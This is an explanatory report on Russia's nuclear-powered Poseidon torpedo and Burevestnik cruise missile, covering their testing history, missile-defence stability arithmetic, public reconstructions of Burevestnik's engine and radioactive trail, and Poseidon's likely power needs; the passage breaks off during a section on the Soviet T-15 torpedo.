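# Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik as a precedent for exotic weapons against a rival's defences

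## What are these weapons, and why would a nuclear power fear its rival's defences?

Poseidon and Burevestnik are two Russian weapons that carry nuclear warheads and are powered by small nuclear reactors. Poseidon is an underwater drone, essentially a very large torpedo. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, which flies through the air like a small pilotless aircraft, whereas a ballistic missile arcs through space. Because a reactor hardly runs out of fuel, either weapon could in principle travel thousands of kilometres by a roundabout route and approach the United States from a side that American defences do not watch. Exotic weapons are unusual delivery systems like these, built to reach their targets by a route or method that existing defences do not cover. Russia has tested both weapons but by late 2026 had not announced that either was ready for combat duty.

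President Vladimir Putin unveiled Poseidon and Burevestnik in his annual address to the Russian parliament on 1 March 2018, 17 days before a presidential election. *Russia's Invincible Weapons* (Cooper) lists the six weapons he presented: a heavy intercontinental ballistic missile called Sarmat, the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered drone Poseidon, an air-launched hypersonic missile, a hypersonic glide vehicle and a laser of unspecified purpose. *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* (Reif, 2018) noted that one of the animated films accompanying the speech showed warheads descending on what looked like southern Florida. Putin presented the weapons mainly as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and to American missile defence. He complained that other governments had ignored Russia's objections: "Nobody wanted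 to talk to us. Now listen to us" (WHYY, *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can't be intercepted*, 2018).

The cruise missile had no public name until Russians chose "Burevestnik", the storm petrel, in a vote on the Defence Ministry's website. Its Russian designation is 9M730, and NATO calls it Skyfall. In October 2025 the chief of Russia's General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that it had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) describes this flight as the missile's first long-range test. Putin then ordered the armed forces to prepare bases for it. Seven months later he was still saying that work on both weapons was in its final stage, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces — Putin*, a report by the state news agency TASS. Russia had declared the missile's testing complete,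 but in August 2026 the aircraft that record Russian missile tests gathered again on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, which suggests that Russia still had more to learn about it. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) quotes a Norwegian analyst who recognised the pattern from earlier test seasons.

Poseidon became known earlier, under the name Status-6, through a leak in November 2015 that Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear 'Super Weapons' Aimed at US* judges deliberate. NATO calls it Kanyon. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's own reactor had then started and driven it for a time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of the class that is to carry Poseidon in service, was due to join the navy in 2020. It first went to sea on 17 August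 2026, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026), and can reportedly hold six of the 24-metre weapons. Russian experts expect the navy to receive the submarine within a year or two and the first Poseidons to begin ocean patrols before 2030, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*.

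### Retaliation and the two kinds of stability

Nilsen classes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon. A second strike is retaliation with the nuclear weapons that survive an enemy's first attack, and deterrence between large nuclear powers rests on it. A government considering a nuclear attack has much more reason to care about how many of its rival's warheads would still land on its own territory in retaliation than about how many the rival owned beforehand. Two states live in mutual vulnerability when each could devastate the other even after being struck first.

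Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons (silos, submarines in port, bombers on their runways) and the command system that would order their use, to reduce the number of weapons the enemy can launch. A state can do this with nuclear warheads and, increasingly, with conventional ones, because an accurate enough conventional missile can destroy some targets that once required a nuclear explosion.

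Strategists distinguish two kinds of stability in this arrangement. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first or to escalate during a confrontation. It suffers when striking first brings a large advantage, because the stronger side may be tempted to disarm its rival, and the weaker side, expecting this, may want to fire its missiles while it still has them. These pressures can arise even if neither government wants a war. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure on either side to build more weapons, or new kinds of weapon, in response to the other. The same step can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken the other. For example, a state that hides more of its missiles at sea may add to the arms race, but it also has less reason to panic in a crisis.

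A missile defence can make a first strike more effective, even if the government building it only wants to protect its citizens. Interceptors that could do little against a full-scale attack might stop many of the few missiles left after a successful counterforce strike. Starchak (2026), in *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, describes the scenario that took hold in Moscow, in which the United States would strike first with its superior non-nuclear precision weapons and then use missile defence to repel the retaliation. Starchak calls this conviction paranoid and recalls that many experts in both countries thought the American defence could not do much to blunt Russia's arsenal, then or later. But he treats the fear as a real influence on Russian policy.

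### The ABM Treaty and what came after it

In the preamble to the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union declared that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. The first aim is called arms-race stability and the second crisis stability. Arms-race stability is easier to explain. If one side builds interceptors, the other can restore its position by adding missiles, and it will certainly not agree to give any up. Gronlund (2018) points out in *Putin's Nuclear Weapons Announcement Ratchets up Arms Race* that both governments understood this when they signed the treaty.

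The treaty's central rule barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. It allowed two local sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the defence there within a couple of years. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. This ban would have ruled out the space-based interceptors of Golden Dome, the American homeland defence programme announced in 2025.

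President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. He wanted to defend against a small attack by a state such as North Korea or Iran. His administration then deployed Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which destroys warheads by colliding with them. Radars and satellites track the incoming missile, and a three-stage rocket climbs into its path and releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into the warhead in space. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the force began in 2004 with five interceptors in Alaska. It reached its present size of 44 in November 2017, with 40 in Alaska and four in California.

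Forty-four interceptors is fewer than half the number the treaty permitted at a single site, so the count alone did not require the United States to leave. But the treaty barred it from using them to defend all fifty states, which is the system's purpose, and a rival might reasonably worry more about that purpose than about the count. Once the radars, command network and kill vehicle exist, adding interceptors is largely a matter of money.

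It would cost a lot, though, and the interceptors have a middling record. About half of the tests of each of the two main kill vehicles succeeded, according to figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in FAS's *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*. The older type had hit in two of four attempts. In 2016 the GAO concluded that flight tests had not shown that the system could protect the US even from the limited threat it was meant for (Isaacs, 2016, *GAO Issues Blistering Report on National Missile Defense*).

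Results have improved since. In 2017, thirteen years after declaring the system operational, the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, first tested an interceptor against a target of intercontinental range. The test succeeded, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Successfully Conducts First Test of GBI Against ICBM-Style Target*. In March 2019 two interceptors fired together hit another such target, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. The agency once hoped to field the planned replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor (NGI), in 2028 and now aims for a demonstration flight in 2029. CSIS puts the development contract, which includes twenty interceptors, at $17 billion, or $850 million each if the whole sum is divided among them.

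### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the Russian worry easier to judge. Suppose that each interceptor has a probability of 0.56 of destroying the warhead at which it is fired, a little better than the test record of the older kill vehicles. Suppose also that the defender fires four at every warhead, and that each hits or misses independently of the others. A warhead gets through only if all four miss:

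(1 − 0.56)⁴ = 0.44⁴ ≈ 0.037

Only about 4% of the warheads that the defence engages will reach their targets. But at four interceptors per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads.

This example uses 1,500 as a round number for the Russian arsenal, just under the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads in New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty whose term ran to February 2026. It also considers an American first strike that leaves Russia with 75 warheads, and a United States that has built 400 interceptors. The average number of warheads that would arrive in each case is as follows.

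| American interceptors | Russia fires all 1,500 warheads | Russia fires the 75 that survived a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 75 |
| 44 | about 1,489 | about 64 |
| 400 | about 1,404 | about 3 |

Against the full arsenal, even 400 interceptors stop only 96 warheads and let some 1,400 through. Against the 75 that survive a first strike, the same 400 can engage every warhead with 100 interceptors to spare, and about three get through. A defence therefore matters most when its owner combines it with a first strike. Reif gives this as Russia's stated concern: existing American defences would not work against its large and sophisticated arsenal, but American nuclear forces, conventional strike weapons and improving defences might together threaten its second strike.

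The bottom row also shows why defences alarm people who care about crisis stability. Russia would land about 1,400 warheads if it fired first, but only three if it waited to be struck. Without any defence, the figures would be 1,500 and 75. That difference is still dangerous, but no attacker could disregard the threat of 75 nuclear explosions in retaliation. The interceptors therefore remove most of Russia's reason to wait. For arms-race stability, the relevant figure is the four interceptors that the defender must buy for every additional warhead that survives. At the average contract price of the next generation of interceptors, this comes to $3.4 billion per warhead, though later ones ought to be much cheaper because the contract includes the cost of development.

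The most generous assumption behind these numbers is that the first strike succeeds. To leave 75 warheads out of 1,500, the attacker must destroy 95% of the arsenal, including missiles on submarines and on road-mobile launchers that Russia moves around so that they can't all be found. The calculation also leaves out decoys. If each of the 75 surviving warheads travelled with nine indistinguishable decoys, the defence would face 750 targets. The 400 interceptors would cover 100 of them, including only ten warheads on average, so about 65 warheads would arrive. For similar reasons, Gronlund considers the present system easy to defeat with countermeasures.

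Another weak point is that raising 0.44 to the fourth power assumes the interceptors miss independently of one another. They share designs, radars and software, so a single fault could make all of them miss. If the chance of such a fault is one in ten, the average number of arrivals in the last cell of the table rises from three to ten, and the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk that all 75 get through.

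The estimate also leaves out one possibility that favours the defence. If there were time to fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire another only after a miss, up to the same limit of four, each warhead would use 1.7 interceptors on average, and 44 interceptors could engage about 25 warheads. Nobody outside the programme can say how often a real attack would allow enough time for this.

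Even if the figures in the most favourable cell are right, a cautious American president would not think it safe to attack. There is still about a 94% chance that at least one of the 75 warheads lands, and one warhead can destroy the centre of a city. But Russian planners also have to prepare for an incautious president, and for interceptors that do not exist yet.

The table also gives a first idea of how useful an exotic weapon is. The American interceptors collide with warheads in space, so they cannot hit a missile that flies low through the atmosphere or a drone that travels under the sea. In the last cell, where 96% of the ballistic warheads fail, one warhead that the interceptors cannot engage is equivalent to 27 that they can, provided that it survives the first strike and reaches its target. In the cell that resembles the world of 2018, with 44 interceptors and an intact Russian arsenal,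 it adds only one to a total of 1,489. Poseidon and Burevestnik therefore make sense as insurance against a defence that the United States might build, but were nearly superfluous against the one it had built.

Some analysts think this fear is entirely misplaced. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* argues that limited defences help stability because they raise the threshold for an attack. The arithmetic supports this for small attacks. A state considering firing two or three missiles, to frighten the United States or end a war early, would have to expect to lose them all, and firing fifty to be sure of a result is a much graver decision. On this view, Russia keeps its second strike because no planned defence would make the whole United States invulnerable. The argument holds as long as defences stay limited. American officials describe the interceptors they have now, but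 Russian planners have to guess at those of the 2030s because their own submarines and missiles take a decade or more to build (the shipyard began work on the *Khabarovsk* in 2014).

Russia was a trailing state, one that is behind in a technology and fears that its rival's lead will remove its ability to retaliate. Other states may end up in the same position if artificial intelligence makes defences much better than 44 interceptors with a mixed test record. The Russian case is the closest available precedent for how a trailing state might react when its rival has, or merely claims, a defensive edge.

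## How does Burevestnik work, and could it reach its target?

Burevestnik adds to Russia's second strike only if it can reach the United States, and that depends on a kind of engine that nobody had flown before. The engine works much like an ordinary jet engine, but with a different source of heat.

### A jet engine heated by a reactor

In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes incoming air and burning kerosene heats it. The hot air expands through a turbine, which drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back and pushes the missile forward. Because the kerosene only supplies heat, a reactor that runs hot enough can replace it, and the missile can fly for as long as the reactor and the rest of the machinery keep working.

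In a direct-cycle engine, air flows through narrow channels in the hot fuel of the reactor core. In an indirect-cycle engine, a sealed loop of molten metal, molten salt or compressed gas carries heat from the reactor to a heat exchanger, which heats the air outside the core.

The sealed loop holds back radioactive material much better, but its coolant, pumps and heat exchanger are heavy. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, a June 2026 study by MIT researchers Hecla and Kemp, cites NASA design work in which the reactor and pumps of such a system weigh about a tonne. The direct cycle is lighter and simpler but releases more radioactive material, because radioactive atoms diffuse out of the fuel into the passing air and the hot air wears particles off the core and carries them away. Moisture or debris in the intake can also disturb the chain reaction.

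A reactor is in some ways worse than a flame at heating the air in a jet engine. Its materials usually can't get as hot, and the air loses some of its pressure from the compressor as it passes through the reactor's narrow channels. A reactor also changes power slowly, so designers have often added a small fuel burner behind it for when the aircraft needs thrust quickly.

Burevestnik also needs help to launch. In the Russian videos, a solid-fuel rocket ejects it from its canister, and two boosters then carry it onwards. Hecla and Kemp suggest that the boosters take the missile a safe distance from the launch site before the reactor starts. They may instead have only stood in for the nuclear engine in early tests of the airframe.

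### Project Pluto

From 1957 to 1964, the United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Project Pluto. The missile was to use a ramjet, an engine that has no compressor or turbine and relies on the missile's speed to compress incoming air. Ramjets work best at three to four times the speed of sound and poorly at lower speeds. Pluto would have flown at treetop height at 3.5 times the speed of sound, climbing briefly to release a nuclear weapon over each of several targets, which might be hours or even days apart.

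In 1964 engineers ran a full-size reactor for the missile in Nevada, mounted on a railway car. It could run for five minutes and produced 513 megawatts, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous*, an NPR report on the MIT study. Hecla and Kemp give 460 megawatts. The engine worked, but the government cancelled it.

Accounts of the reason differ. CSIS cites unresolved environmental and safety concerns, including the reactor's lack of shielding and the risk that a test flight would irradiate populated areas. Hecla and Kemp write that Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for nuclear propulsion. Both explanations are probably true, since a government will tolerate considerable danger for a weapon it needs. By 1964 the United States had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and no Soviet defence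 could have stopped many of them. A nuclear cruise missile would have taken longer to reach the same targets and contaminated the land along its route. The same objection applies to Burevestnik unless defences become able to stop Russia's ballistic missiles.

A less famous American project, a nuclear-powered version of the Snark cruise missile, resembles Burevestnik more closely. Snark was a subsonic intercontinental missile in US service from 1959 to 1961, and engineers studied fitting it with a direct-cycle nuclear turbojet. They hoped this version would fly for up to 200 hours at nine-tenths of the speed of sound. But Snark was very large, weighing almost 22 tonnes with its ordinary engine, and the nuclear powerplant alone would have weighed about four tonnes.

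### Reconstructing the missile from video

When news of Burevestnik emerged, many observers assumed that Russia had revived Pluto's ramjet. Russia has published very little evidence either way, so Hecla and Kemp worked mainly from a few short Defence Ministry clips, satellite images and photographs of debris from an accident. In a video of the factory, they identified the manufacturers of a desk, a fire extinguisher and a hand pallet truck and looked up the dimensions. They used these to lay a perspective grid over the picture and measure the missile. It is about 9.5 metres long, with a wingspan of 5.6 metres, making it bigger than any other Russian cruise missile.

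Burevestnik's shape is evidence against a ramjet. A supersonic missile needs short, thin, sharply swept wings and a carefully tapered body to reduce drag. Burevestnik has long, slightly swept wings and a blunt body, much like Russia's subsonic Kh-101. To check the speed, Hecla and Kemp tracked puffs of dark smoke behind the boosters. Once a puff has mixed with the surrounding air, it stops moving relative to that air, so the distance the missile moves away from it between frames gives the airspeed. They estimated Mach 0.79, plus or minus 0.13.

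The next step was to work out how much heat the engine needs. They calculated the drag with a method developed by Lockheed and NASA, after checking that it reproduced flight measurements of the American Tomahawk missile. They estimated the weight, about 3.3 tonnes give or take 0.8, from 13 missiles of similar build. A missile like this needs about 3.45 kilonewtons of thrust to hold its speed, and a nuclear turbojet would need about 1.25 megawatts of heat for each kilonewton:

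3.45 kN × 1.25 MW per kN ≈ 4.3 MW

The power estimate is uncertain by 1.3 megawatts either way. Pluto's reactor produced over a hundred times the estimated power. Climbing, or turning sharply near the target, could briefly require more than 15 megawatts, and a fuel burner might supply part of that. A ramjet at Burevestnik's speed would need more than 50 megawatts just to cruise. To fit in the available space, its reactor would have to produce over a kilowatt per cubic centimetre, three to five times what any known air-cooled reactor has achieved. For these reasons, Hecla and Kemp almost entirely rule out a ramjet.

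The two researchers then tested whether a 4.3-megawatt reactor would fit by simulating the neutrons, airflow and heat in cores of different sizes and fuels. One core that worked was 50 centimetres across, half fuel and half air channels a few millimetres wide. It ran on uranium enriched to 95%, in a ceramic that withstands hot air. An indirect-cycle system seemed much harder to fit, which left the direct-cycle turbojet as the most likely engine.

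The study infers the reactor from a fire extinguisher, and its calculation assumes that the ministry's videos show the real missile and that nuclear energy supplies most of its power. Hecla told NPR that a direct cycle was almost certain, but the paper's conclusion leaves open whether the cycle is direct or indirect. The study therefore shows that such a missile could fly, but other evidence is needed to show that one did. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College who took no part in the work, draws the same limited conclusion in Michigan Public's report, calling the weapon "almost certainly a terrible idea", though not an impossible one.

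One of the missile's measurements also fits poorly with the reactor. The simulated reactor is 70 centimetres in diameter, including a layer of beryllium oxide that reflects neutrons back into the core. Hecla and Kemp compare that with the width of the missile's body, which is 85 centimetres. But they measured the body's height as only 56 centimetres, so the reactor would stick out unless the body bulges around the engine. A narrower core might solve the problem, perhaps with plutonium, which can sustain a chain reaction in a smaller volume. The choice of fuel and the claim of a comfortable fit are therefore less certain than the estimate of 4.3 megawatts, which comes from the drag and the efficiency of the engine cycle.

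### The flight of October 2025

Russia claims that Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025, an average of 933 kilometres an hour. Depending on air temperature, that is Mach 0.76 to 0.80, almost exactly the speed in the study. The agreement is only weak evidence, because the study's margin of error covers the speeds of most subsonic cruise missiles, and anyone inventing a flight would also have chosen a believable speed.

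The evidence that a launch took place is better. Norway's military intelligence service confirmed one from Novaya Zemlya, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025). Russia had closed a large area of airspace around the archipelago that day, and ships and aircraft that support missile tests were in place, according to TWZ's *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia* (2025). The missile reportedly flew northeast and then circled for hours. Novaya Zemlya is only about 850 kilometres long, so without circling the missile would have had to travel far across northern Russia.

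The duration of the flight indicates whether the reactor powered it. Hecla and Kemp allow about 1,090 kilograms for the core and its shielding. The same weight of kerosene would supply an engine drawing 4.3 megawatts of heat for about three hours, or 2,800 kilometres. A more efficient conventional engine would go further, but still far short of 14,000 kilometres. Fifteen hours at that power would take 5.4 tonnes of kerosene, more than the missile's entire weight of about 3.3 tonnes. So if the flight lasted anything like 15 hours, the reactor powered it, and the missile was the first nuclear-powered aircraft in history. (American and Soviet bombers carried working reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, but those reactors never drove the engines.) Norwegian officials say that the missile flew significantly longer than before, without giving a figure. The only source for the exact duration is the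 Russian General Staff.

If that word is good, the engine produced

4.3 MW × 15 h ≈ 64.5 megawatt-hours

of heat. Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases about 23 megawatt-hours, so the flight split roughly three grams. A core built like the simulated one would hold something like 300 kilograms of uranium, and the missile would have used about one part in 100,000.

In practice, wear therefore limits the missile's range, rather than fuel. Neutrons make metals brittle, open tiny voids in them and cause them to stretch slowly under load. Radiation also damages electronics and lubricants. Hecla and Kemp expect these effects to stop the missile after tens to hundreds of hours, long before it runs out of uranium. That is still long enough for a roundabout approach, since fifty hours at this speed would cover more than the circumference of the Earth. But it makes the missile much less suitable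 for staying in the air for weeks, waiting for an order.

### The radioactive trail

A reactor light enough to fly leaks neutrons, and the neutrons turn some of the surrounding air radioactive. Hecla and Kemp put this at 5 terabecquerels or more for every megawatt-hour, where one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. For the October flight this comes to

64.5 MWh × 5 TBq per MWh ≈ 320 TBq

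The figure is close to a minimum because it assumes about a tonne of shielding, which is nearly all the mass allowed for the shielding and core combined. The simulations imply roughly 470 to 690 terabecquerels with a more realistic 250 kilograms of shielding, and 2,000 to 3,000 terabecquerels with none.

These totals overstate the danger because at least 95% of the activity comes from argon-41, which forms when ordinary argon in the air absorbs a neutron and has a half-life of 1.8 hours. At the minimum rate, about 56 terabecquerels would be in the air at any one time, and about a ten-thousandth of that would remain a day after the flight.

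In the simulations, less than 1% of the radioactive argon forms inside the reactor core, because so little air is there at any moment. The rest forms outside, mostly within about a kilometre of the missile. An indirect-cycle engine would therefore leave much the same trail of argon, although press accounts often blame the direct cycle for irradiating the air as it passes through the engine. An indirect engine's sealed loop would, however, hold back fission products, the fragments of split uranium atoms. The flight produced about three grams of these. Hecla and Kemp do not estimate how much escaped, though they expect most of the gaseous fragments to leak out. Fragments such as iodine-131, which lasts for days, and caesium-137, which lasts for decades, would matter more than argon to anyone living downwind.

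Norway's radiation authority had measured nothing abnormal five days after the flight, though a spokesperson warned that it was early, according to The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile* (2025). The nearest mainland station is about 900 kilometres from the launch pad, and its staff change the air filters weekly. Even a prompt measurement could hardly have detected the argon, which would have decayed on the way and, as an inert gas, passes through filters. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the reactor ran. It is stronger evidence against a badly damaged core, which would have released iodine and caesium that filters do catch.

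### Failed tests and the Nyonoksa accident

Russia began testing Burevestnik around 2016. According to reports cited by Hecla and Kemp, more than a dozen launches failed before 2020, though US intelligence counted at least two as partial successes. In 2017 Russia lost a nuclear-powered missile at sea, and US intelligence later expected Russia to send ships to recover the wreck from the seabed.

On 8 August 2019 an operation of this kind killed five employees of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. A crew had just raised a reactor from the floor of the White Sea, near the Nyonoksa test range, when an explosion hit their barge. Radiation briefly rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russia's weather service reported short-lived fission products in the air there and later deleted the report. Doctors told journalists that injured men were contaminated with caesium-137. The international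 network that monitors nuclear tests had detectors along the plume's expected path, and Russia switched off several of them over the following week.

Hecla and Kemp conclude that the reactor's chain reaction restarted during the recovery. The strongest evidence is the short-lived fission products, which would have decayed in a reactor that had lain on the seabed for months, so new ones must have formed at the time of the explosion or shortly before it. They do not say what restarted the reaction, but seawater is an obvious possible cause. Water slows neutrons, slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, and a core full of open channels floods easily. TWZ's *Here Is How Russia's Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works* identifies the reactor as probably the one lost in 2017, but the Barents Observer considers this unproven.

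Russia then moved the tests to Pankovo, a remote launch site on Novaya Zemlya that it had used before. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) found signs of preparations there in satellite radar images from August 2021. In October 2023 Putin announced that tests had succeeded and that mass production would soon begin, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Presidential pronouncements* (2023). Two weeks earlier a commercial satellite had photographed a trailer of about the right size for the missile beside the launch pad. C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that many Western experts were sceptical about the weapon, and Russia released no footage or technical details to persuade them.

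The long flight of 2025 makes it hard to doubt that the missile is feasible. However, an expert quoted in The Insider's *Russia adopting the Burevestnik after just one test is a publicity stunt* calls it unreliable, and a single success can't refute that, since even a missile that works only 30% of the time could succeed in one test.

### Bases and readiness in 2026

Russia seems to have chosen a deployment site for Burevestnik before it knew that the missile worked. In September 2024 Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, identified a probable site in satellite images. It is about 480 kilometres north of Moscow, next to Vologda-20, a large nuclear weapons storage facility, so the warheads would not have far to travel. In *Busting the Burevestnik*, Lewis and Eveleth (2024) discuss why Russia would put such a hazardous system so close to major cities and suggest that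 bureaucratic politics may be driving the project. According to CSIS, Russian state media have since reported that modified launchers for two existing missiles, Iskander and Oreshnik, could also fire Burevestnik.

These options differ widely in how well they would protect a retaliatory weapon. The United States can target the Vologda site in advance because its location is now public. A missile on a truck is much harder to find, but Russia would have to carry a reactor and a nuclear warhead on its own roads. Hecla and Kemp raise the possibility of launching the missile early, when Russia expects an attack. It would then be safe from a first strike on its base, but Russia would have to be willing to launch a nuclear weapon before a war had started.

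Recording aircraft gathered on Novaya Zemlya in August 2026. Russia also sent an airborne radar aircraft, placed ships on both sides of the archipelago and restricted the airspace off Pankovo, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026). The test season normally runs from August to October, but one observer of the ships warned that they might only be rehearsing. It is unclear whether a launch followed.

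Official Russian timetables are a poor guide to when Burevestnik will enter service. Sarmat, the heavy ballistic missile from the same 2018 speech, was originally due that year. Although it uses technology that Russia mastered decades ago, it made its first known successful test flight in four years only in May 2026, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

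### Getting past the defences

Suppose that Burevestnik enters service and that some missiles survive to take off. They would fly low, because the curve of the Earth hides a low object from a radar on the ground. With both heights in metres, a radar can see about this far in kilometres:

distance ≈ 4.1 × (√height of radar + √height of missile)

A radar 20 metres up would detect a missile flying at 30 metres from about 41 kilometres away. CSIS gives 40 kilometres as a typical detection range, which leaves just over two minutes of warning before a subsonic missile reaches the radar. At the average speed of its October flight, Burevestnik would take about two and a half minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile gives up to half an hour of warning.

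Any cruise missile can fly low for part of its journey, but the denser air causes more drag, so a missile that burns kerosene uses up its fuel sooner. Burevestnik's nuclear engine lets it stay low for thousands of kilometres and take an indirect route, for example by approaching the United States from the south. The longer it flies low, the more likely it is to hit a hill, so it needs very good guidance, though this is less of a problem over the ocean.

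The defender's best remedy is to put the radar higher. By the same formula, an aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the missile from about 410 kilometres, which gives 26 minutes of warning, enough to send a fighter. Satellites are less useful during the cruise, because the missile's heat is faint and hard for infrared sensors to distinguish from the ground's. They might detect the boosters at launch and alert other sensors many hours before the missile arrives, but the alert would not reveal its route.

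Burevestnik has few protections once detected. Hecla and Kemp see no design feature that would make it harder to detect on radar than an ordinary cruise missile, and its size may make it easier. It flies at about the speed of an airliner. Defenders have shot down many cruise missiles in Ukraine, in Israel and over the Red Sea, and Hecla told NPR that he saw no reason why this one should be much harder to hit. William Alberque, a former director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told TWZ that its radiation makes it easy to track, but it seems doubtful that this could guide an interceptor. Air absorbs most of the radiation within a few hundred metres, so a detector has to be close to the missile or inside its trail, which drifts with the wind. Detectors are better suited to confirming afterwards that a test took place.

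The interceptions in recent wars also somewhat overstate how well a defender would do against Burevestnik. Ukraine and Israel expected attacks and had concentrated their defences around likely targets. The United States has thousands of kilometres of coast and border, and a missile with almost unlimited range can be routed through a stretch where no radar aircraft is flying. In a nuclear war, Burevestnik would probably arrive last because its flight takes most of a day, and earlier explosions might already have destroyed many of the defender's radars and airfields.

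Nobody outside the two governments can reliably estimate Burevestnik's chances of reaching its target. If only one in three survives a first strike, works properly and evades the air defences, each missile's value in the earlier example with 400 interceptors falls from 27 ballistic warheads to nine. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia deploys about 1,796 strategic warheads. With Russia's forces intact, 20 Burevestniks would add only about 1% to that total, even if they all arrived.

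## How does Poseidon work, and could it reach its target?

A small reactor suits a torpedo better than a missile. Seawater cools machinery far more effectively than air, and it bears the vehicle's weight, so designers can use heavier equipment. Poseidon is also much bigger than Burevestnik. In *Poseidon*, Lemmer (2022) puts the torpedo at about 25 metres long and 1.5 to 2 metres wide, whereas a standard heavy torpedo is 53 centimetres wide.

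Public knowledge of Poseidon's performance comes from a slide shown on Russian television in November 2015, statements by Russian officials, and inferences by outside analysts. The slide gave a range of 10,000 kilometres, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*. Early reports put its speed at 100 knots, or 185 kilometres an hour. Officials have been vaguer. In October 2025 Putin said that no other unmanned vehicle matched its speed and depth, and that "there is no way to intercept it", according to National Security Journal.

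Most outside analysts now assume a speed of about 70 knots (130 kilometres an hour) and a depth of 1,000 metres for Poseidon. Lemmer puts an ordinary torpedo at about 50 knots and an American attack submarine at about 25. H I Sutton, a naval analyst who runs the website Covert Shores, thinks 70 knots plausible and 100 too fast. In *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, he also rejects reports that the weapon is supercavitating, meaning it travels inside a bubble of gas to reduce drag. A supercavitating torpedo needs a rocket, because a propeller has nothing to push against inside the bubble, and Poseidon has the wrong shape and propulsion to travel this way.

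### The power needed for 70 knots

Outsiders commonly assume that Poseidon has a liquid-metal-cooled reactor and a pump-jet (a propeller enclosed in a duct), according to Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone*. The hot metal would boil water, and the steam would drive a turbine that turns the propeller. Russian engineers have experience with such reactors because the Soviet navy used them in its Alfa-class attack submarines.

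A rough calculation shows how powerful the reactor has to be. The power needed to push a body through water rises with the cube of its speed:

power = ½ × water density × drag coefficient × surface area × speed³

A torpedo of Poseidon's size has about 150 square metres of surface, and 0.0025 is a reasonable drag coefficient for a smooth, slender body with fins. At 70 knots, which is 36 metres a second:

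½ × 1,025 × 0.0025 × 150 × 36³ ≈ 9 million watts

If just under a quarter of the reactor's heat becomes thrust, the reactor must produce about 40 megawatts, roughly nine times the estimate for Burevestnik. Reaching 100 knots would take nearly 120 megawatts. The independent blog bmanalysis similarly judges in *Poseidon* that a reactor of several to a few tens of megawatts makes the claimed speeds possible in theory, but that 100 knots would require an extraordinarily efficient design.

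Putin has said that Poseidon's reactor is a hundred times smaller than a submarine's, according to IntelliNews' *Russia tests nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, Putin says*. A modern Russian submarine reactor produces about 190 megawatts of heat. If Poseidon's reactor were also a hundred times less powerful, the torpedo would reach only about 25 knots. But Putin was referring to size, and a reactor that small could still drive the torpedo at 70 knots if it produced about twenty times as much power per cubic metre as a submarine's. That would be very difficult, and Russia has published no evidence that its engineers have done it.

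### From the T-15 to the slide on television

The Soviet Union first planned a giant nuclear torpedo in the early 1950s, when it had nuclear weapons but no good way to deliver them to the United States. Stalin approved the T-15, a battery-powered torpedo meant to attack naval bases such as Pearl Harbor and Gibraltar. According to *Has Russia Resurrected a Soviet-Era Super Weapon Delivery System Concept?* (Rule, 2014), it was to weigh 40 tonnes and run at 29 knots for half an hour, which works out to a range of 27 kilometres. The country's first nuclear submarine was to carry a single T-15 in a tube in its nose.

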